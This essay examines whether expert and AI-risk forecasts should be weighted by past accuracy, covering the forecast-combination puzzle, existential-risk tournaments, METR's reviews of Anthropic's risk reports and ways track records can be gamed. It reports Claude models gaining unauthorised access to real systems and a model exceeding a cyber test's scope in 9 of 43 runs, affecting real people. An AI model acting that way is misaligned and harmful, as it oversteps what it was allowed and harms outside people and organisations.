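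The bias is real and would also affect a test that leaves out two tosses at a time, though less, so it probably counted against weighting in the 49 panels as well. But it is so large in the example because a single answer can change the experts' relative weights by a factor of four. An organiser with only ten calibration questions has weights that are this sensitive to single answers, whether or not anyone tests them.

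A much larger test supports Cooke's side. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible way of dividing the questions in 62 studies, most of them older, and accuracy weights beat a simple average in 45. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both of the later analyses, but the underlying data are public. More seriously, the main comparison uses the same score the weights are designed to raise. It also covers only numerical quantities, so it provides no direct evidence about inverse-Brier or exponential weights on yes/no questions.

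### A test on the Great Barrier Reef

Hemming, Hanea and colleagues are more cautious, concluding in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* that weighting can help but is not guaranteed to. They applied the classical model to forecasts from 58 people, who had worked in eight groups using the IDEA protocol to predict 13 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral would be bleached at the next survey. For the typical group, statistical accuracy was 0.36 with equal weights and no higher with any of the four versions of accuracy weights, though three of those versions produced more informative ranges.

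The 13-question exercise tested the weights on the same questions that had produced them, which normally favors weighting, so a tie on accuracy is not encouraging. But one exercise of that size cannot outweigh 49 panels. The two sets of results are also more alike than their conclusions suggest, since in both, accuracy weights narrowed the ranges without making them more accurate.

The reef data also confirm that the averaging method matters. Suppose one expert gives a range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11. IDEA usually averages the bounds, which gives a range of 5 to 6. This range is as narrow as the originals, but neither expert believes it. A linear pool of their probability curves covers both possibilities. On the classical model's combined score, the typical reef group scored 0.14 with averaged bounds, 0.41 with an equally weighted linear pool, and 0.60 with the best version of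 accuracy weights. Switching to a linear pool therefore improved the score more than adding accuracy weights did, and it required no calibration questions. SaferAI's ransomware study already uses a linear pool, because its program draws one expert at random for each simulated result.

### Shuffling answers to see whether skill is real

Accuracy weights make sense only if some experts are really better than others, not just luckier. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers within each panel. For a panel of 15 experts and 10 questions, a computer creates a fictional expert by picking one of the 15 answers to each question at random. It creates the next from the answers that remain, and continues until there are 15 fictional experts. The fictional panel has the same answers as the real one, but nobody on it is consistently good or bad. After 1,000 shuffles, the analyst knows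 how much the scores would vary through luck alone.

The real panel's average statistical accuracy landed in the top 5% of the shuffled results in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas luck alone would put it there in two or three. Shuffling reproduced the real panels' lowest scores even less often than their highest, which suggests that track records are better for identifying poor experts than for identifying the best. Luck could still account for the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

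An organiser with yes/no forecasts could run the same test. Shuffling answers among the assessors doesn't change the panel's average Brier score, because each answer keeps its score, but it changes how far apart the assessors' averages are. If the real averages are no further apart than the shuffled ones, the record gives no reason to weight anyone differently.

Even when experts differ in skill, the differences may be too small, or the calibration questions too few, for anyone to set better weights than equal ones. Cooke and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue that equal weights can be as good as accuracy weights only if the experts don't differ in skill, and that evidence of real differences is also evidence against equal weights.

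### The forecast-combination puzzle

In theory, weights that reflect past accuracy should beat a simple average, but economists and statisticians have found for decades that the simple average often wins. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast-combination puzzle in 2004. Wang and colleagues cite many examples in their review. In M4, a forecasting competition with 100,000 data series, a simple average of several methods came third on the yearly series. In a study of forecasts of economic growth and unemployment, few of the more elaborate schemes beat equal weights.

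The most common explanation is that the weights are themselves estimates, and their errors carry over into the pool. Suppose two assessors make independent errors that are zero on average, with variances v₁ and v₂. If the first has weight w, the pool's error variance is

V(w) = w²v₁ + (1 − w)²v₂

This is lowest at w* = v₂/(v₁ + v₂), and any other weight adds a penalty:

V(w) = V(w*) + (w − w*)² × (v₁ + v₂)

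Equal weights incur this penalty because w* is usually not exactly one half, and estimated weights incur it because of estimation error. Estimated weights are therefore more accurate on average only if their typical error is smaller than the distance between w* and one half.

The engineer and the AI model from the earlier example had mean Brier scores of 0.10 and 0.15. If those scores are used as the error variances, the best weight for the engineer is 0.60, which is 0.10 more than an equal weight. If the errors follow a bell curve, a weight estimated from 20 questions has a standard error of about 0.11. Because that is larger than the 0.10 difference, equal weights would do slightly better. The two methods would perform equally well at about 23 questions. Even the perfect weight would lower the pool's error variance by only 4%, from 0.0625 to 0.06.

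*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, a 2015 review of the research, adds a second explanation: conditions change, so weights that suited the past no longer suit the present. Wang and colleagues recommend the simple average where there is little past data or where such a change seems likely, and both are true of AI risk.

In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue that simple averages appear to match weighted ones in large part because the tests miss real differences. They simulated two forecasting models for which the best weights were 25% and 75%. With fewer than 1,000 observations, a standard statistical test detected their advantage over equal weights less than half the time. A finding of "no significant difference" in a small study, such as Clemen's with 14 panels, is therefore weak evidence that the methods are equally good.

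Frazier and colleagues show that the puzzle disappears if the analyst fits the forecasting models and their weights in one step, so that each model adapts to its role in the pool. This works for statistical models but not for human experts, because the analyst cannot refit a person's judgment.

### Tournaments and recent tests

The Good Judgment Project is often cited as proof that selecting forecasters by track record works. It won a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, in which ordinary citizens forecast world events. The project picked a small group of superforecasters from more than 3,000 participants based on their results. Colson and Cooke point out that this amounts to giving zero weight to 98% of the participants, and they count it as support for accuracy weights.

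It shows that selecting people by record can work when there are thousands to choose from. But it doesn't test whether weighting the remaining people by record beats weighting them equally, and a panel of nine specialists is too small to discard 98% of its members.

In a closer comparison, *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), McAndrew, Codi and colleagues collected forecasts of US Covid-19 cases and deaths every month from January to June 2021. The forecasts came from computer models and from people on two public forecasting sites, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open. The team then compared equal weights with weights chosen to minimise past errors. The result depended on how they handled missing forecasts. The average human forecaster had not submitted 71% of the possible forecasts, compared with 34% for the average computer model.

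For deaths, accuracy weights made the human pool worse when the team included only people who had answered the current survey, but better when it included everyone who had ever answered and filled in missing forecasts. The reverse was true for the computer models. The study had only 12 quantities to forecast, and McAndrew and colleagues call the choice between the two methods "still unclear".

More recent work is just as mixed. In *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), estimated weights beat equal weights in simulations, even with few observations, but brought no clear or consistent benefit on real data. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part i* (2025) describes weather models with poor records that gave good forecasts for Chamonix, in the French Alps, during a period in December, but whose weights had already fallen so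 low that they stayed near zero throughout.

Two papers are more favourable to weighting, at least for panels of uneven ability. *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that weighting helps most when a few well-informed people sit on an otherwise weak panel, and only a little when the average member is already good. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports a similar pattern for panels of language models, where equal weights perform well until unreliable members join.

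### How many resolved questions a record needs

Suppose two forecasters truly differ by 0.02 in mean Brier score, and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15 (an illustrative figure). Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.15/√n. For the true gap to equal two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out luck,

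0.02 = 2 × 0.15/√n, so n = (0.30/0.02)² = 225

Even 225 questions give only an even chance of passing the threshold, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below 0.02 as above it. For an 80% chance, the organiser needs about 450. The number rises steeply as the gap shrinks:

| True gap in mean Brier score | Questions for a two-standard-error gap | Chance that the better forecaster is ahead after 20 questions |
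|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | over 99% |
| 0.05 | 36 | 93% |
| 0.02 | 225 | 72% |
| 0.01 | 900 | 62% |

Detecting the 0.017 gap between superforecasters and the best AI systems on ForecastBench would take about 310 questions. Questions that depend on the same event provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions, because one surprise can decide them all.

An organiser can use a record without first ruling out luck, since a 72% chance of getting the order right is better than guessing. But weighting helps little when forecasters differ only slightly in accuracy. With error variances of 0.10 and 0.12, by the earlier formula, estimated weights need about 120 questions to match equal weights, and even perfect weights would reduce the pool's error variance by less than 1%. With variances of 0.10 and 0.25, a handful of questions is enough, and perfect weights would reduce the error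 variance by 18%.

Accuracy is harder to compare when the questions are about rare disasters. Suppose the true probability of each disaster is 2%, and one assessor always says 2% while another always says 5%. The first scores better, but by only 0.0009 per question on average. The standard deviation of the difference is 0.0084, so a gap of two standard errors takes about 350 questions, about seven of which would end in a disaster such as a billion-dollar cyberattack.

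### When weighting helps

Accuracy weights are most likely to help when assessors differ a lot in skill, when their skill is stable, and when each has answered enough questions to show the difference. Skill probably varies widely on a panel that anyone can join. It may vary less when every member has passed a strict selection, and equal weights are then hard to beat. Weighting is more useful for reducing the influence of clearly poor assessors than for ranking the good ones.

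On the cyberattack panel, the standard error of the gap between two forecasters' scores over 20 questions is about 0.034. The reviewer trails the engineer by 0.15, more than four standard errors, so that difference is very probably real. The AI model trails the engineer by only 0.05, about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be luck. A cautious organiser could treat the engineer and the AI model as equally good, assign both their mean score of 0.125, and use inverse-Brier weights. They would then get 40% each and the reviewer 20%, for a pooled estimate of 8.8%.

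That is below the regulator's 10% limit, whereas the equally weighted average of 12.3% is above it. The release would depend on whether accuracy on 20 questions about other topics justifies halving the influence of the only assessor independent of the company.

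## Whether a record on short-term questions says anything about AI safety claims

The 20 questions that gave the panel its scores must have been about fairly frequent events, such as benchmark results or newly found software flaws. Billion-dollar cyberattacks are too rare for anyone to build a record on them, and catastrophes are rarer still. An organiser who uses those scores to weight forecasts of disaster is assuming that skill at predicting frequent events carries over to rare ones. Nobody can test that assumption fully before the disasters happen or fail to happen, but one large tournament offers a partial test.

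### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants deliberated in four stages and earned rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, according to its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median superforecaster said 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds.

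The tournament also asked about the near term, and by mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that luck could explain. Members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

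On AI the groups did differ. The institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
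| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Treated as yes/no forecasts, these give the experts a mean Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82. Both are much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

The four results may not justify giving experts far more weight on AI, because all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each outcome and multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this calculation assumes that the outcomes were independent. Together, the four results may be little stronger evidence than one of them alone, which would favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1.

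### What a missing correlation can show

The institute also checked whether participants who were more accurate on short-run questions gave different estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This matters directly for weighting. For any set of weights that add up to 1,

weighted pool − simple average = ρ × c × σ

where ρ is the correlation between the assessors' weights and their estimates, c is the standard deviation of the weights divided by the mean weight, and σ is the standard deviation of the estimates. Suppose the estimates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the weights have one of half their mean, and the correlation is 0.05. Weighting then moves the linear pool by about 0.4 of a point. So unless the rule gave nearly all the weight to a few people, weighting the participants by short-run accuracy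 would have left their combined estimate for 2100 about where it was.

Short-run skill may still be useful for long-run questions. The correlation is between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their opinions about AI risk, and nobody yet knows whose opinion about 2100 is accurate. If the best short-run forecasters had all leaned toward one view of AI risk, that would have been some evidence for that view, but they didn't.

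A modest correlation could also have gone undetected. With 169 people, a correlation must reach about 0.15 before it is unlikely to be due to luck. Scores on 38 questions are also noisy, which pulls correlations toward zero. If 40% of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill and the rest was luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.13.

The long-run estimates are noisy too. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the answers by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute expected tournament participants to be less affected by the format. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would make their estimates less reliable.

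Another problem is that many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. Expecting little change improved a forecaster's score on those questions but hurt it on the AI questions. A combined score could hide a relationship that exists for AI questions alone, and four AI outcomes are too few to look for it separately.

### Why near-term questions barely separate the two sides

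Even a long and accurate record would not help much to choose between forecasters who disagree about 2100 but expect the same things before then. If two forecasters both give a near-term event a 30% chance, they get the same score whether or not it happens. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators.

In 2023, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, to find questions on which they disagreed. Over eight weeks of reading and argument, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Both groups looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds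 the most. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical pair of one worried participant and one sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

That is about 5% of the disagreement. An organiser who waits until 2030 and reweights the two sides by their results will therefore learn little about which side is right about 2100, unless the results are very surprising.

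Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They suggest a less charitable explanation, which is that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result that could embarrass them is due soon. But the same pattern would appear if the danger came from systems much more capable than those of the next few years, which is roughly what the worried group believes.

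### Who foresaw recent AI progress

The 2022 forecasts predate ChatGPT, and more recent ones give a fuller picture of who forecasts AI well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies expected progress a little too soon. Someone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

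Some of the misses were very large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecasts were more aggressive than most, but still expected AI to reach only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

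These comparisons are useful, but they aren't a ranking of skill. Todd scored a selection of predictions, including some informal ones, and nearly all the surprises were in the direction of faster progress than expected. In such a period, someone who always predicts fast progress will beat a careful forecaster on many questions. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, so a test based on those questions would have favored cautious forecasters more.

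The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how quickly a group's record can go out of date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers its eighth wave, in April and May 2026. The panel forecast METR's "time horizon", the length of the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

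In the same survey, the median superforecaster expected the time horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, and the median expert expected 2030. This reversed the pattern from 2022, when superforecasters expected slower progress on AI benchmarks than experts did. Weights based on the 2022 results would penalize superforecasters for views that many of them seem to have abandoned.

### Lab staff know more and have a stake in the answer

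Company leaders did well in Todd's comparison, but that may not justify giving people inside AI companies more weight on safety. They see unreleased models and internal test results long before anyone else. But predicting fast progress also helps a company attract investors, so their commercial interest favored the forecasts that turned out to be right. On safety, their commercial interest favors low estimates of danger, because a high one can stop the company from releasing a model.

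The average squared error of an estimate, measured from the true probability, has two parts:

average squared error = variance + bias²

Suppose the engineer's estimates scatter around the true risk with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the outside reviewer's with a standard deviation of 8. On neutral questions, the engineer's average squared error is 9 and the reviewer's is 64. If the engineer also lowers estimates about the employer's own models by 10 points, knowingly or not, the engineer's average squared error on those questions rises to 9 + 100 = 109. A record built on other topics would reflect the engineer's knowledge but not this bias, so weighting by that record would favor the engineer even on the questions where the reviewer's estimates are better.

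An organiser could measure a consistent bias and correct for it, but only by using resolved questions on which the same employer had something to lose. Such questions exist for claims about safeguards and incidents, but there are not many yet.

It is also unclear whose record counts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend, as low. A few weeks later, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported a much gloomier personal view from a senior employee. The statements are compatible, because the company was rating models it had already built and the researcher was talking about AI in general. But a scheme that treats a company as one assessor would miss disagreement among its employees. It would be better to collect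 private forecasts from named staff and score each person separately.

### What in an outside review could be scored

METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the company's "low" risk rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

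That conclusion will be very hard to score. "Low" is not a number, and the claims supporting it in Anthropic's report use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". Numbers would help, but there are too few reviews to test them. METR had also agreed with the company's overall conclusion in its October 2025 review of sabotage risk, and did so again in two reviews of the risk from automated research. If the four reviews had covered four separate risks of 5% each, there would still have been an 81% chance of no catastrophe. Four outcomes without a catastrophe therefore do little to show whether a reviewer who says 0.1% is right or should have said 5%.

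Other parts of the reviews are easier to check. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. Anyone with the survey data could confirm or refute this the same day. METR also thought that the survey was too small and badly framed, and that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish the report's conclusion. It agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since. Scoring only the final verdict would give METR and Anthropic equal credit, even though METR considered Anthropic's argument inadequate.

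Claims about what a model can do are also testable. In June 2026, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR had run the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. To score the judgement, someone would need to choose the projects, define success, assign a probability to "probably", and have the model attempt them.

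In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If the threshold is precise enough, later measurements could show who was right, possibly within months. This makes the disagreement more useful for a track record than another verdict of "low".

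Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the immediate problem is a lack of evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators' work without waiting for outcomes. That is a sensible substitute where no score is possible, but it depends on what companies allow. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluators had extensive access to internal data, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

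In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and called on other companies to do the same. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge and argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to fill this role. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Those ties are a reason not to treat METR's errors as independent of Anthropic's when setting weights, though they don't show that METR's judgements are wrong.

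Regular access could at least produce more judgements to score. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favours assessing a whole company periodically over assessing one model at each release. If evaluators gave probabilities for the same set of checkable claims every few months, they would build a record much sooner.

### Stand-ins for safety claims

An organiser who wants such a record can replace "Is this model safe?" with narrower questions that will have answers. Here are some possible ones:

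| Stand-in | Example question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incident count | Will the company report more than five cases next year of its models entering outside systems without permission? | The count depends on how thoroughly the company looks |
| Evaluation result | In what share of runs will the next model break the rules of a fixed cyber test? | Behaviour in tests may differ from behaviour in use |
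| Safeguard test | Will an outside team get past the bioweapon filters within 100 hours? | The answer depends on the team's skill and access |
| Audit finding | Will an auditor find that monitoring covered all internal use last quarter? | The company may control what the auditor sees |

Incident counts depend on how the search is done, although they seem the most objective measure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and in July reported three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real systems. In August it found a fourth case in a batch of transcripts that the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no more of similar severity. A forecast of "three or fewer" would have looked correct in July and wrong in September. A question about incidents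 should therefore specify who searches, what they search, and by when, because otherwise a company could appear safer, and improve its own forecasting record, by searching less.

Evaluation results are more numerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. A forecast of 20% for each run would have earned a mean Brier score of 0.166, compared with 0.205 for a forecast of 1%. But the runs all tested one model on one challenge, so they are closer to one forecasting question than to 43. The testers had also turned off the safeguards that come with Anthropic's generally released models, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

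Forecasters who consider only whether a safeguard will be broken can miss simpler failures, such as the safeguard not being applied. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic introduced the filters in May 2025 but did not run them on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. A forecaster who considered only attacks could have correctly predicted the result of every attempt to break the filters during those eleven months and still overestimated how well they protected the public.

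A short-term question used as a stand-in also has to be relevant to the larger claim. The sceptics in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds more than theoretical arguments, which favours questions about evaluation results over, say, questions about AI revenue. Even so, the best question of that kind closed only a twentieth of the gap. A good record on stand-ins is a better reason to trust a forecaster on near-term claims, such as whether a particular safeguard works, than on the chance of extinction.

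### When a forecast changes the outcome

Forecasts of AI risk are supposed to influence decisions, and this can make track records misleading. Suppose a company fixes a flaw before release because the reviewer put the risk of a billion-dollar attack at 30%, and the fix cuts that risk to 2%. If no attack follows, the reviewer scores 0.09 and the engineer, who said 2%, scores 0.0004. The reviewer's forecasts then get less weight, even though the warning reduced the risk.

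Companies do act on such assessments. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August, after internal evaluations found major progress in coding and cybersecurity. Because of the pause, nobody can check any predictions the evaluators made about what would have happened without it.

Making each forecast conditional on the company releasing the model unchanged, and scoring it only if that happens, is an obvious remedy, but it creates a selection problem. Suppose 80 of 100 models each carry a 2% risk and the other 20 each carry a 30% risk. One assessor can tell them apart, while another says 2% every time. If the regulator blocks all 20 models that the better assessor flags, only the 80 safer ones are scored, and the two assessors have identical records on those. The records therefore don't show which assessor can spot dangerous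 models, which is the ability the regulator needs.

Conditional questions can also mislead forecasters. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Governments were more likely to require masks when many people were dying, so a forecaster might predict more deaths "if masks become mandatory" while believing that masks save lives. Similarly, a company is more likely to release a model after reassuring test results, so a forecast of the risk "if the company releases it" may be lower than the forecaster's estimate of the risk from releasing it today. Karger and colleagues suggest asking people to assume that the decision takes effect immediately, with everything else unchanged, which makes the question clearer but doesn't help resolve it.

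Scoring forecasts on tests that go ahead whatever anyone predicts avoids part of the problem. If assessors forecast how a model will behave in a fixed evaluation run before any fixes, their warnings can't change the result, and forecasts about models that are never released to the public can still be scored.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

Some questions will never resolve in time, whatever the wording. For these, Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring. The organiser splits forecasters with strong records into two separate groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. A forecast f earns a penalty of

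(f − other group's median)²

Intersubjective accuracy is skill at predicting other people's forecasts, and measuring it doesn't require knowing the outcome. When two groups predict each other's forecasts, and everyone expects the other group to work hard and report honestly, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the truth.

The incentive can also lead forecasters to agree on a poorly researched answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if all three agree. They could agree on 500 million after serious work, on 100 million after a quick search, or on zero after no work at all. In each case, no forecaster gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the serious work, only the agreement on 500 million is stable. The method therefore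 needs some participants whom the others already trust to do that work, and a past record is one way to find them.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021. Each person answered ten questions about conditions at the end of the month, such as the weather, oil prices and Covid-19 cases. Some expected a prize for accuracy against the outcomes (outcome scoring) and others for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), while a control group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, a standardised error where lower is better, the medians were −0.53 for outcome scoring, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group. On a comparison using each person's full range of estimates, outcome scoring did slightly better than reciprocal scoring, at −0.61 against −0.51.

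This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the intended use. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, so participants had good reason to expect the panel to try to be accurate. When two groups predict each other's estimates of extinction risk, neither expects its estimates to be checked against an outcome.

Shared errors are a further weakness. Karger and colleagues' mathematical model assumes that each forecaster's evidence is right on average. If everyone's evidence is off in the same direction, forecasters will predict one another well and earn excellent scores. The tournament's AI questions show that skilled forecasters can all be wrong in the same direction.

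Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using what only they know. An engineer who has privately tested a safeguard and believes the risk is 2%, but expects the other group to say 10%, does best by answering 10%. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, because someone in the other group may then have the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But that argument doesn't work for confidential test results, which the other group can't find by searching, so the method loses the main advantage of including lab staff.

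In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people who were better at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues also found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other participants' forecasts of it. Weighting forecasters by this skill, called intersubjective accuracy, would therefore lower the combined estimate. This is weak evidence that the risk is low, because people tend to assume that others think as they do, so those near the median tend to predict it well even if it is wrong. For example, if the median forecast is 3%, someone who believes 3% and assumes everyone agrees will predict it perfectly, while someone who believes 30% and guesses that the others are at 15% will be 12 points off.

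Collusion is easier than when forecasts are scored against outcomes. Two friends on opposite teams can agree on a number without doing the work. Each team's answer is a median, which limits a small group's influence but doesn't eliminate it. If four members of a team of twelve agree to report a very low risk, the median falls from the middle of the eight honest forecasts to a point between the second- and third-lowest of them. Honest members of the other team who suspect this will score better by lowering their own forecasts.

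Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership secret, watching how forecasters reason, and using more than two teams or scoring people against randomly chosen members of other teams. These measures would make it harder for two friends to find each other, but they would do less against a company with employees or fake accounts on every team, because the people behind them would already know which answer the company wants.

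## How an accuracy record can be gamed

Scores based on real outcomes are harder to fake than endorsements, because nobody on the panel decides the outcomes. But an assessor can build a good record without being a good forecaster, or earn one honestly and then misuse it.

### A perfect record from 1,024 accounts

Suppose an organiser lets anyone join the cyberattack panel and weights members' forecasts by their scores on ten yes/no questions. An attacker opens 1,024 accounts, one for each possible sequence of answers (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and uses each to enter its sequence as forecasts of 0% or 100%. Whatever happens, exactly one account gets all ten right and finishes with a Brier score of zero. The attacker needs no knowledge of the questions, and the only expense is the accounts.

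If the organiser gives all the weight to the top scorer, the attacker controls the panel's forecast. Inverse-Brier weights have the same effect, because dividing by a score of zero gives infinite weight. A perfect record might look suspicious, so the attacker can forecast 10% and 90% instead of 0% and 100%. The best account then has a mean score of 0.01, still far better than the engineer's 0.10.

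Exponential weights give the perfect account much less. With η = 1/2, an account with k wrong answers has a weight of exp(−k/2) before rescaling, and the weights of all 1,024 accounts add up to

(1 + exp(−1/2))¹⁰ ≈ 114.5

If the three genuine panelists kept their usual mean scores over the ten questions, their weights would add up to 1.37. The perfect account, with a weight of 1, would get only 0.9% of the total, but the attacker's accounts together would get 98.8%, because each started with the same weight as each genuine panelist. The attacker could then have them all answer 0% on the next question. Alternatively, the attacker could have the other 1,023 accounts stop answering. If the organiser divides the weight only among those who answer, the perfect account gets 42% and the engineer 26%.

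The exponential rule resists this attack if newcomers must share a fixed starting weight. If the 1,024 accounts started with one panelist's weight between them, they would together have about 8% of the total weight after ten questions, and the account with a perfect record would have less than 0.1%. A single account that answered 50% every time would have 17%, so the attacker would have done better with one account than with 1,024.

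Requiring forecasters to stake money has a similar effect. In *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014) designed a betting scheme in which people stake money on their forecasts, and those with better Brier scores win money from those with worse ones. Splitting a stake among several accounts with the same forecast doesn't change the total payout, so nobody gains by creating extra accounts, a property called sybilproofness. An attacker whose accounts cover every possible sequence of answers has half the money on the wrong answer to each question. Lambert and colleagues warn that a scheme in which nobody can lose money encourages fake accounts.

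Longer records help less than they might seem to, because the attacker only has to beat the engineer, not get a perfect record. Guaranteeing a perfect record on 20 questions takes more than a million accounts. But an account that answers 10% or 90% at random has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of scoring below 0.10 on those questions, so 5,000 accounts should produce about one such score.

The attack is easier still when the questions all depend on one event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a forecaster in 2023 facing many questions about US politics in 2025. If the forecaster picks one winner of the presidential election and makes every other forecast as if that win were certain, they have an even chance of an excellent score, and a much better chance of topping the ranking than someone who reports their true uncertainty. An attacker could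 cover both results with two accounts.

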